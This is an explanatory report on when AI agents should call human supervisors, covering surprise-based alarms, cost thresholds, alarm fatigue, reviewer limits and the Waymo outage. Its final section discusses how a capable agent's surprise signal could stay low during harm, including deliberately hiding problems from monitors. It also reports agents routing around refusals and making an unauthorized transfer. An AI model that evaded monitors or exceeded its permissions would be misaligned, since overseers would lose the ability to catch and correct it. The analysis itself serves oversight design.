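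If the agent instead continues until it is clear whether it has repaired the error, the supervisor receives a call only in the other 45% of cases:

0.45 × (0.5 × $200 − $5) = $42.75

Waiting is better by $8.25 if the supervisor is just as likely to prevent the failure later. If the delay lowers the chance of repair from 50% to 40%, the net gain from waiting falls to $33.75, slightly less than the net gain from calling immediately.

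An irreversible step can make a mistake impossible to repair. Typing an airport code in the wrong box does no harm, so the agent can continue and probably correct itself. But if it has chosen the wrong flight and the next step is to pay, it may notice the mistake too late. The agent should pause before a step like that, however good it is at repairing its errors. A monitor that waits for the agent to correct itself therefore has to check what the agent could do in the meantime, as well as what it has already done.

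The wait should also have a limit. The median repair on desktop tasks took two steps, so an error that remains after two steps has at most about a 38% chance of being repaired, down from 55% when the error occurs. Two or three steps is a sensible starting limit for similar agents, and a team can adjust it once it has its own records.

A monitor that could recognize the errors an agent is unlikely to repair would not have to wait to see whether the agent recovers. Duan and colleagues built a predictor called ReCoF, which uses the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. Depending on the model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent failed to repair. When it predicted that an error would remain, it was right about 70% of the time.

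These results come from 238 errors that the researchers had already found by reading the complete runs. A monitor in real use would first have to detect the error. The researchers also didn't test any interventions, so it is unclear how much ReCoF would improve the results of real calls.

### How language models weigh errors against reviews

Designers could leave the decision to the agent and let it ask for help when it thinks it should. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight language models make this choice. They used a simpler cost rule, in which the person is always right and interruptions do no harm. The agent should then act on its own only if its chance of being right is at least

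1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $200, this threshold is 97.5%, so the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2.5%. The fuller rule gave about 14% for the same costs because it allows for reviewers who can't help and interruptions that do harm.

The models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest canceled, or whether readers rated a comment as toxic. Each prompt included a statistic that indicated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, such as the lender's 91% approval rate for applicants with credit scores above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

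All eight models escalated less often when the stated accuracy was higher, but the accuracy they required differed greatly. The table shows the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, estimated from a straight line fitted to its choices. The last column gives the cost ratio at which that accuracy would be the right threshold.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
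|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

A figure above 100% means that the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The prompts for this comparison didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But designers can't guess a model's threshold from its size or maker. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

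The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated without the statistic. The models were overconfident in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

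The researchers then tried to make two of the models follow the cost rule. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| Model | Neither | Told the costs | Longer reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
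| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. It then made one mistake in all the tests, in a case where the two costs were equal. It was also right every time on a movie recommendation task that it had not trained on.

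But when the researchers removed the statistic from the prompt, the trained model invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to apply the rule but not to recognize when it was likely to be wrong. If designers have a reliable estimate of the chance of failure, an ordinary program can make the same comparison without any training. Producing that estimate is harder, and a surprise score could help.

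### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no reliable estimate of the chance of failure, and trying an action to find out might cause permanent harm. Some theorists have therefore studied agents that ask a person, called a mentor, what to do in such situations. The theorists want to know whether such an agent can avoid disasters while asking less and less often.

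*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world and gives each a probability. If the designers set its pessimism to 95%, it keeps the most likely models until their probabilities add up to just over 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. It hands the decision to a mentor if every plan's worst-case result is zero, and sometimes if the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own plan.

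Suppose a robot has never driven down a certain loading ramp. Its observations can't rule out a model that matches the real world except that driving down the ramp ends all rewards forever. If the robot is pessimistic enough to take this model into account, it will avoid the ramp or leave the decision to the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking falls toward zero. By raising the agent's pessimism, designers can also make its chance of causing any particular event that has not happened before as small as they like. This holds within broad limits on how hard the event is to recognize, and designers don't need to know what the event is or how to describe it. The proof assumes that one of the agent's models is exactly right. It doesn't show how quickly the questions become rarer, and the calculations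 are impractical except with very simple sets of models.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) sets an explicit limit on how often an agent that imitates a mentor acts without asking. The agent considers several plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model assigns 70% to "left" and 30% to "right", and another assigns 50% to each, the agent goes left with a probability of 50%, goes right with a probability of 30%, and asks the mentor with the remaining 20%. As the models come to agree, the agent asks less often.

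In a simulated example, the agent recommended restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. It consulted the mentor about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so the agent consulted the mentor on roughly 4% of its decisions. The proven limit on asking is much weaker. It bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and with this example's settings it exceeds 10⁴⁰, so the agent could ask at every step without exceeding it.

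The guarantee also requires that one of the models the agent considers exactly match how the mentor makes decisions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of possible worlds with an assumption about similar situations. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, using it in a similar situation should be almost as safe as asking again:

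difference in safety ≤ L × distance between the situations

Here safety is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and L is a constant.

They first prove that this assumption is not enough. If the right action can change unpredictably from one small group of situations to the next, an agent that asks the mentor for help at a shrinking share of steps has to guess in most groups. In the worst case, a catastrophe then becomes almost certain over a long enough run, even if the mentor would always have avoided it.

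If the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls toward zero as the planned number of steps grows. So does any extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor. The agent mostly follows the policy it has learned and sometimes asks at random to improve it. Before each action, it also looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action, and it asks if even that situation is too different.

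Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent takes T steps, the limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

1 / T^(1/(2n+2))

The next table shows this quantity for a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

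| Numbers describing each situation, n | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

A compressed camera image can contain thousands of numbers, so this limit would barely fall for a robot. These limits are for the worst case, though, and a real agent might ask for help far less often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could help a lot. They also acknowledge that the agent must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

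These results support asking in unfamiliar situations, but they don't directly support a prediction-error alarm. All of these agents decide whether to ask before they act, while prediction error is available only afterwards. Plaut and colleagues also count a situation as familiar if the mentor has shown what to do in a similar one, whereas for a surprise alarm, a situation is familiar if the agent can predict what will happen. A robot that blocks a fire exit with boxes every evening can predict the result accurately, even though nobody has told it that the boxes may go there.

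Designers could bring the two meanings closer by recording which situations a person has reviewed. The agent would then call a person when its situation is very different from any of those, even if its predictions are accurate.

### Robots that hand over control

Robot researchers have built practical systems along similar lines, mainly to collect demonstrations from people when the robot needs them. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) introduced, hands control to a person if either of two scores is too high. One is novelty, measured by how much several copies of the robot's policy disagree about what to do. The other is risk:

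risk = 1 − estimated chance of completing the task

The estimate gives less weight to successes that are further in the future.

Hoque and colleagues argue that novelty alone isn't enough for deciding when to call a human, because some familiar steps leave little room for error. Their examples include bringing a fork close to someone's mouth and placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the things around it. But the robot's risk estimate is reliable only in situations similar to its training, so the robot hands over control in novel situations whatever the estimate. A surprise score could serve the same purpose in the cost rule, as a sign that the estimated chance of failure may be wrong.

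The supervisor sets a budget, such as asking for help at 1% of steps. The robot then sets a threshold for each of its two scores so that 1% of past values exceed it. Since either score can cause a handover, the robot could ask for help at up to 2% of steps. A budget makes the workload easier to plan, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. A robot carrying glass and a robot carrying pillows would ask equally often if their scores were similar.

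ThriftyDAgger also limits how often control passes back and forth. The robot takes over again only when its risk is below the median of its past scores, a stricter limit than the one for handing over. It must also propose actions close to the ones the person is taking. This matters because every handover has a fixed cost:

burden = number of handovers × (switching delay + actions the person takes)

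If switching takes 20 steps and the person then acts for 10, five handovers take 150 steps. A single handover with the same 50 steps of human action takes 70.

In one study, 10 people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the participants' performance on their own task by 58%. The study was small, but it measured how much the calls disrupt a supervisor's other work, which detection rates leave out.

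More recent systems have tried other triggers. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found a mismatch between uncertainty scores and the moments when people chose to step in during simulated driving. Its robot therefore uses people's past interventions to learn when to ask for help. This can reflect concerns that no uncertainty score measures, though the robot may also learn to miss whatever those people missed.

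*Reward-DAgger* (2026) hands control to a person when a separate model estimates that the robot is making too little progress. It compares this method with ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger, the latter of which measures how poorly the robot's policy reconstructs its own proposed action after noise is added. A robot stuck in a familiar place could set off a progress alarm without any prediction surprise. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the quality of ThriftyDAgger's novelty and risk estimates limits how well it works.

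Designers should be careful about copying thresholds from these systems. A robot in training benefits from a demonstration in a new situation even if it would have succeeded alone, because the demonstration improves its policy. In ordinary use, calling a person in that situation may only interrupt them.

### Responses that don't need a person

An agent should respond to many alarms automatically before it calls a person. Slowing down, for example, does little harm. It reduces the damage if something is wrong, which lowers the loss in the cost rule, and it gives a person more time to help, which can raise the chance of repair. If a crate moves in a way that a warehouse robot did not predict, the robot could halve its speed immediately and call the supervisor only if it also mispredicts the next few movements.

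If the likely cause is a faulty sensor, the agent may be able to work without it. Zollicoffer and colleagues' driving agent drops the sensors that cause the most surprise. It trained with sensors randomly missing; without that training, a missing sensor would itself raise the world model's surprise. The agent kept working with up to five failed sensors, though at least one sensor always remained intact.

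When an agent has a single camera and no other sensor, the researchers compare each image with the world model's reconstruction of it. If the difference is more than five standard deviations above the normal average, the agent tries to clean the image and checks it again. If the cleaned image also fails, the agent ignores it and acts on the world model's prediction instead. When an acceptable image arrives, the agent resets its estimate of the situation, because its predictions may have drifted from reality.

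In simulated driving on a four-lane road, this method scored higher than three alternatives under every kind of image corruption in the comparison. For all the methods, corrupting a larger share of the images generally did more harm than corrupting each image more severely. An agent can ignore a few bad images, but the longer it relies on predictions instead, the less it knows about what is around it. A car at 50 kilometers per hour travels about 28 meters in two seconds, and an agent relying on predictions will not see a child who runs into the road during that time.

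Designers should therefore limit how long an agent may act on predictions alone. When it reaches that limit, the agent should move to a safe fallback. For a car whose sensors have failed, Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest pulling over. The agent can then call a person, who no longer has to decide within seconds.

The right fallback depends on the machine. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not for a car in a fast lane or a robot arm holding a heavy load over a walkway. A software agent could keep reading files and drafting changes, but wait for someone's approval before running any command that alters or deletes data.

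## False alarms and the limits of human reviewers

Even when an agent handles most alarms itself, the ones that reach a person may be mostly false, because real problems are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, of which 10 need review. Its surprise alarm has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2.5% per task, about as good as the best detector in the surgical robot tests. Each day, the supervisor receives

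true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.025 ≈ 250

Fewer than 4% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The table shows how this changes when problems are more or less common.

| Tasks that need review, out of 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | False alarm rate that would make half real |
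|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 248 | 28% | 0.96% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 250 | 3.7% | 0.095% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 250 | 0.4% | 0.0095% |

When problems become ten times rarer, the false alarm rate must also fall about tenfold. Conformal calibration would need at least 1,050 normal runs to guarantee a rate of 0.095%, and about 10,500 to guarantee 0.0095%. The higher alarm threshold needed for the lower rate would also miss more real problems.

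A supervisor might still accept 250 false alarms a day if a missed problem could do serious damage. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 12.5 hours, or most of two people's shifts. But a reviewer who has dismissed 200 false alarms may not examine the next alarm as carefully as the first.

### Hospital monitors

Hospitals have studied this problem for decades because most alarms from patient monitors need no action. The usual term is alarm fatigue, which *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* describes as staff becoming desensitized, so that they may respond late, inadequately or not at all. Studies often measure only late responses or only missing ones, though these are different failures.

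In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, only 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward were actionable, meaning that they led to treatment or a consultation, or should have.

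The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off when no staff were in the room. They checked whether the time the nurse took to enter or look in varied with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Median response (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 75% of alarms (minutes) |
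|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 |

Intensive care nurses responded more slowly overall as false alarms increased. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Nurses eventually reached nearly all of these patients, but any visit counted as a response, so some visits an hour after the alarm may have been routine checks. A visit that late would effectively be no response for a patient who needed help within minutes.

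The study can't show that false alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses or how sick the patients were, and nurses may have learned, correctly, that a particular patient's alarms were usually harmless. CHOP, the hospital where the team works, describes a later study in which nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute. That suggests they could often tell which alarms mattered.

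*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to measuring absent responses. The researchers recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms from ten newborn babies in intensive care. Of the alarms that sounded when no nurse was in the room, only 26% brought one in within 90 seconds. The other 74% include both late and absent responses.

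Ignoring an alarm was often reasonable. The median alarm for low blood oxygen, the most common kind, lasted only 10 seconds. Nurses received each alarm on a handheld device and used what they knew about the baby to decide whether to go. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses therefore acted similarly to a monitor that waits to see whether an agent fixes its own error.

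Staff can also keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms when there are many others. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. When there were 48 more alarms an hour, staff took about 10 seconds longer to confirm low-severity alarms, but less than half a second longer to confirm high-severity ones. Confirming an alarm only silences or acknowledges it, so these times don't show how well staff treated the patients.

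### Control rooms

Industrial plants have gone further than hospitals in setting numerical limits on alarms. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation. An operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the plant recover. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

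Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites industry guidelines from 1999, under which two alarms in ten minutes are manageable and five are probably excessive. The supervisor in the earlier example would exceed both levels if they handled all 259 alarms in an eight-hour shift, an average of 5.4 every ten minutes.

The article also describes two experiments that tested these limits on a simulated pipeline. In the first, students handled up to ten alarms in ten minutes without slowing down, but took longer when there were 20. In the second, which *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* describes in more detail, 25 professional operators worked through hour-long scenarios with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They spent an average of 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest.

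At the highest rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue began to form. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. They had no other work in these experiments, so a real supervisor with other duties would probably fall behind at a lower alarm rate. Handling an alarm on a simulated pipeline may also take less time than working out why a software agent has stopped.

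People may struggle with alarms because most are false or because there are too many. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) tested both explanations by varying the share of alarms that mattered (2%, 6% or 10%) and the time between alarms (1, 4 or 8 seconds). The time between alarms affected how well people detected the important ones, but the share did not. All three shares were low, so making half of the alarms real might still help. But the result suggests that raising the share from 2% to 10% won't help much if the supervisor still receives as many alarms.

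### How users of AI agents respond to requests

Software agents often ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, researchers have to include some that a careful person would reject.

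In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid participants, one permission prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of participants rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses by default in place of most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

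The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier does better than people. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same at the start.

Reviewers were more cautious in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40% of requests for actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, but their policies had already decided other cases, so the two groups didn't review the same mix. Each person in the human-in-the-loop group saw seven overreaching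 actions, while Anthropic's testers each saw one. People may be better at spotting problems when they see them more often. If so, supervisors would find problems hardest to spot when they are rare.

Some users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script will delete. An alarm that displays only a surprise score would have the same weakness.

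As people gain experience with an agent, they may also move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for newer users. The interruption rates don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments.

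The agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and in 11% it stopped to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Both kinds of stop are useful, but an agent can't ask about missing context if it hasn't detected that anything is missing.

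In the earlier example, the surprise alarm flagged 9.5 of the 10 daily problems. If the supervisor recognized only 13.6% of those, the same share as Anthropic's testers, the company would stop about 1.3 problems a day.

### The Waymo outage

In the previous examples, people receive too many alarms over hours or weeks. The workload can also jump within minutes, as it did for Waymo, a driverless taxi service.

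On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark across major roads. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm its choice before crossing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The outage caused a sudden rise in confirmation requests, and a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

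Fortune reported that some cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. One resident saw five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo paused the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

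Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Afterwards, it began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark traffic signals "more decisively", and said it would revise its emergency plans.

Waymo did not describe a surprise score or say that prediction error triggered these confirmation requests, so the outage is evidence about the limits of human reviewers but not about how well surprise detects problems. A surprise alarm could still produce the same backlog if an unfamiliar event affected many agents at once.

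Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considers several explanations, including lost wireless connections and poor systems for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's later account supports the view that requests exceeded the staff's capacity, but it doesn't say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted.

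The update reduces the number of calls by letting the cars make more decisions without human help. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually handle a dark signal. But people confirmed some of those crossings, and Waymo's account doesn't include how often a person changed the car's decision. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much safety the calls added, or how much of it is lost with the update.

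### Why one cause can overwhelm a team

Staffing plans based on the average number of calls work only if agents ask for help at different times. Suppose one supervisor oversees 300 warehouse robots, each robot calls once every ten hours on average, and each call takes one minute. That makes 30 calls an hour, so the supervisor is busy half the time. If the calls are independent, the average wait is about 30 seconds, and six or more calls in the same minute should happen about once every seven weeks.

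Suppose a power cut leaves only the emergency lights on, and all 300 robots call at once. The last robot waits almost five hours, and the average wait is about two and a half hours. Answering every call within ten minutes would take 30 supervisors.

This is barely visible in the average workload. The robots normally make 21,600 calls in a 30-day month, so one power cut a month adds only 1.4%. A manager who looks at monthly totals would conclude that one supervisor is enough.

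Surprise alarms are especially likely to go off together when robots share a world model. If the model's training data didn't include red emergency lighting, every robot's predictions will fail in the same way when those lights come on. A software update can also trigger the alarms without any change in the environment, as happened when Dubey used a monitor on a different language model without recalibrating it.

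Many alarms from a single cause can also hide a more serious problem. In 1994, a lightning strike upset the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and set off alarms every two to three seconds for several hours. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes how the operators didn't notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator's summary, adds that the control screens didn't give the operators an overview of the process.

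### Filtering alarms before they reach a person

Having a second system check each alarm can reduce the workload. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and the second reasons more carefully about anything the first flags. On real commands from the company's employees, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

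The next table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Filter | False alarms | Dangerous actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 849 | 9.3 | 1% |
| Both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

The second stage removes more than 800 false alarms but misses about one more danger. This is worthwhile if a tired reviewer would have overlooked several dangers among the 849 false alarms, but it could make things worse for a reviewer who checks every action carefully. Anthropic advises against relying on the classifier alone for high-stakes infrastructure.

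The agent can also respond to a blocked action by trying something safer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. The old system would have required a person's approval for 720 of them. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and rejected 7. The agent found another way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

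In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar design at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption.

An agent that keeps trying after a refusal may also find a way around it. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limit. Anthropic's system therefore calls the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

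### Grouping alarms

When many alarms have the same cause, a person should have to answer only once. During a power cut, the supervisor could receive one message that 300 robots have stopped because the lights are out, instead of 300 separate calls. Waymo's update does something similar by giving every car information about the outage.

When a reviewer gives one answer to a group of alarms, a wrong answer affects every agent in the group. Grouping can also hide an unrelated problem, such as a robot that stopped in the dark because it had hit someone. Designers can limit both risks by trying the answer on a few agents first, and by keeping an alarm out of the group if the shared cause doesn't explain all of its features.

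Sometimes the agents also need help in a particular order. Smith points out that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving certain cars first. A queue that treats each car separately would not account for that order.

Grouping alarms on a screen by priority is easier than grouping them by cause, but the benefit is less certain. In the student experiment, grouping by priority improved performance by about 40% at the highest alarm rate, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. The professional operators gained less, possibly because they had fewer high-priority alarms.

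### Budgets and ranking by stakes

A daily budget limits how many alarms a supervisor receives. If the company in the first example sets a limit of 50 and the supervisor takes alarms in the order they arrive, the supervisor will see about 19% of them, including only 1.8 of the 9.5 real ones. The company therefore needs a good way to choose which alarms to include. It also needs an exception for emergencies, because a shared fault could use up the whole budget early in the day.

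Ranking alarms by stakes is better than handling them in the order they arrive. People already do roughly this, as when the pipeline operators and the Swedish emergency staff prioritized the most serious alarms.

Ranking alarms helps only if few of them count as urgent. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At 259 alarms a day, about 13 would be high priority, which one person could examine carefully. But if the system underestimates the stakes, a serious problem may stay at the bottom of the list all day. For example, it would have ranked the PocketOS deletion low if it had relied on the agent's judgment that the volume was only for testing.

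Operators can also switch off a nuisance alarm for a limited time, which the industry calls shelving. The time limit matters because a faulty sensor may detect a real problem while its alarm is off.

Cutting alarms has a drawback too. Stanton et al. concluded from earlier studies that strategies for reducing alarms had been less successful than expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. A company can avoid some of this loss by keeping unsent alarms in a log that the supervisor can search.

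Training seems to help only modestly. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual on managing them and 46.9% afterwards.

### When nobody answers

Any limit on alarms means some agents will wait without an answer, so designers have to decide what an agent does in the meantime. For example, when Claude Code runs without a user to ask, Anthropic's system ends the session after repeated refusals. Ending the session is usually safe for a program that edits files, although it could leave a change half-finished.

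Stopping was a poor default for Waymo's cars. Smith argues that a system shouldn't count as able to reach a safe state on its own if it pauses in an active lane when a human driver wouldn't. Pulling over would have been better, and Waymo eventually had its cars do so.

Designers should also test what happens if every agent uses the default at once. One car parked at the curb causes little trouble, but hundreds looking for parking during a blackout could block the streets that fire engines need. Koopman raised the same concern about an earthquake. For a large fleet, a safe default may need to limit how many agents keep working once the queue reaches a certain length.

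### Checking what did not reach a person

All these measures can hide problems, so a team also needs to review some of the tasks that raised no alarm. But random checks find very little when problems are rare. In the first example, the alarm misses one problem every two days, and about 9,700 tasks a day go unflagged. A reviewer who checks 100 of these tasks at random each day would find a missed problem about once every 195 days.

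A run of clean checks is also weak evidence that the alarm works. After 30 days and 3,000 checks without a problem, the team could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.1% of the unflagged tasks needed review. About the same share of all tasks needed review, so an alarm that caught nothing could produce the same result. The team would make better use of its time by checking mainly payments, deletions and other high-stakes tasks.

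The team can test its reviewers more quickly by planting known problems among the real alarms, as Anthropic did with its testers. The planted cases add to the workload, and they have to look realistic or the reviewers will learn to recognize them. But they measure how often reviewers recognize a real problem, which the detector's own statistics leave out. In the first example, where the supervisor recognizes only 13.6% of detected problems, improving the detection rate from 95% to 99% would stop about one more problem every 18 days. Keeping detection at 95% and raising the supervisor's recognition rate to 50% would stop about 3.5 more problems every day.

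## Whether a capable agent could suppress the signal

Better reviewers help only if the agent's surprise score triggers a call. Almost none of the agents tested so far acted to lower their own scores, but a more capable agent's score could stay low during a serious problem for three reasons. First, the agent could correctly predict the result of its own harmful act, a possibility that follows directly from how the scores work. Second, training could teach it to avoid triggering calls. Experiments show that agents learn to avoid surprise when rewarded for it, but not yet that they learn to avoid calling a person. Third, the agent could deliberately hide the problem, though this is still an inference.

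### Harm that goes as planned

An agent that plans an action usually expects it to work. Suppose a company's software agent sends money to an account it has no permission to pay, and its world model gives the transfer a 95% chance of going through. The surprise is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, if the transfer succeeds, and −log 0.05, or about 3.0, if the bank blocks it. The alarm is therefore more likely to go off when a safeguard stops the misconduct than when it succeeds. An alarm about a blocked attempt is still useful, but the bank's list of refused payments would give the same warning without a world model.

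One theory of decision-making makes this link between goals and low surprise explicit. The free energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their long-term surprise low. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, apply it to choices by treating an agent's goals as predictions about where it will end up:

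value of a plan = −KL[ outcomes the plan is likely to produce ‖ outcomes the agent wants ]

The second distribution gives desired outcomes a high probability and unwanted ones a low probability, so unwanted outcomes cause more surprise. In an agent built this way, the surprise score would measure how far events departed from the agent's goals. If those goals differed from the supervisor's, the agent would call a human at the wrong times.

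A harmful action can get a low surprise score even when the agent has no bad intentions, as with the robot that blocks the fire exit every evening. A coding agent that has seen thousands of changes to website settings might predict that a change will take a site down and make it anyway because its instructions mention only speed. Its score would be low because it expected the outage.

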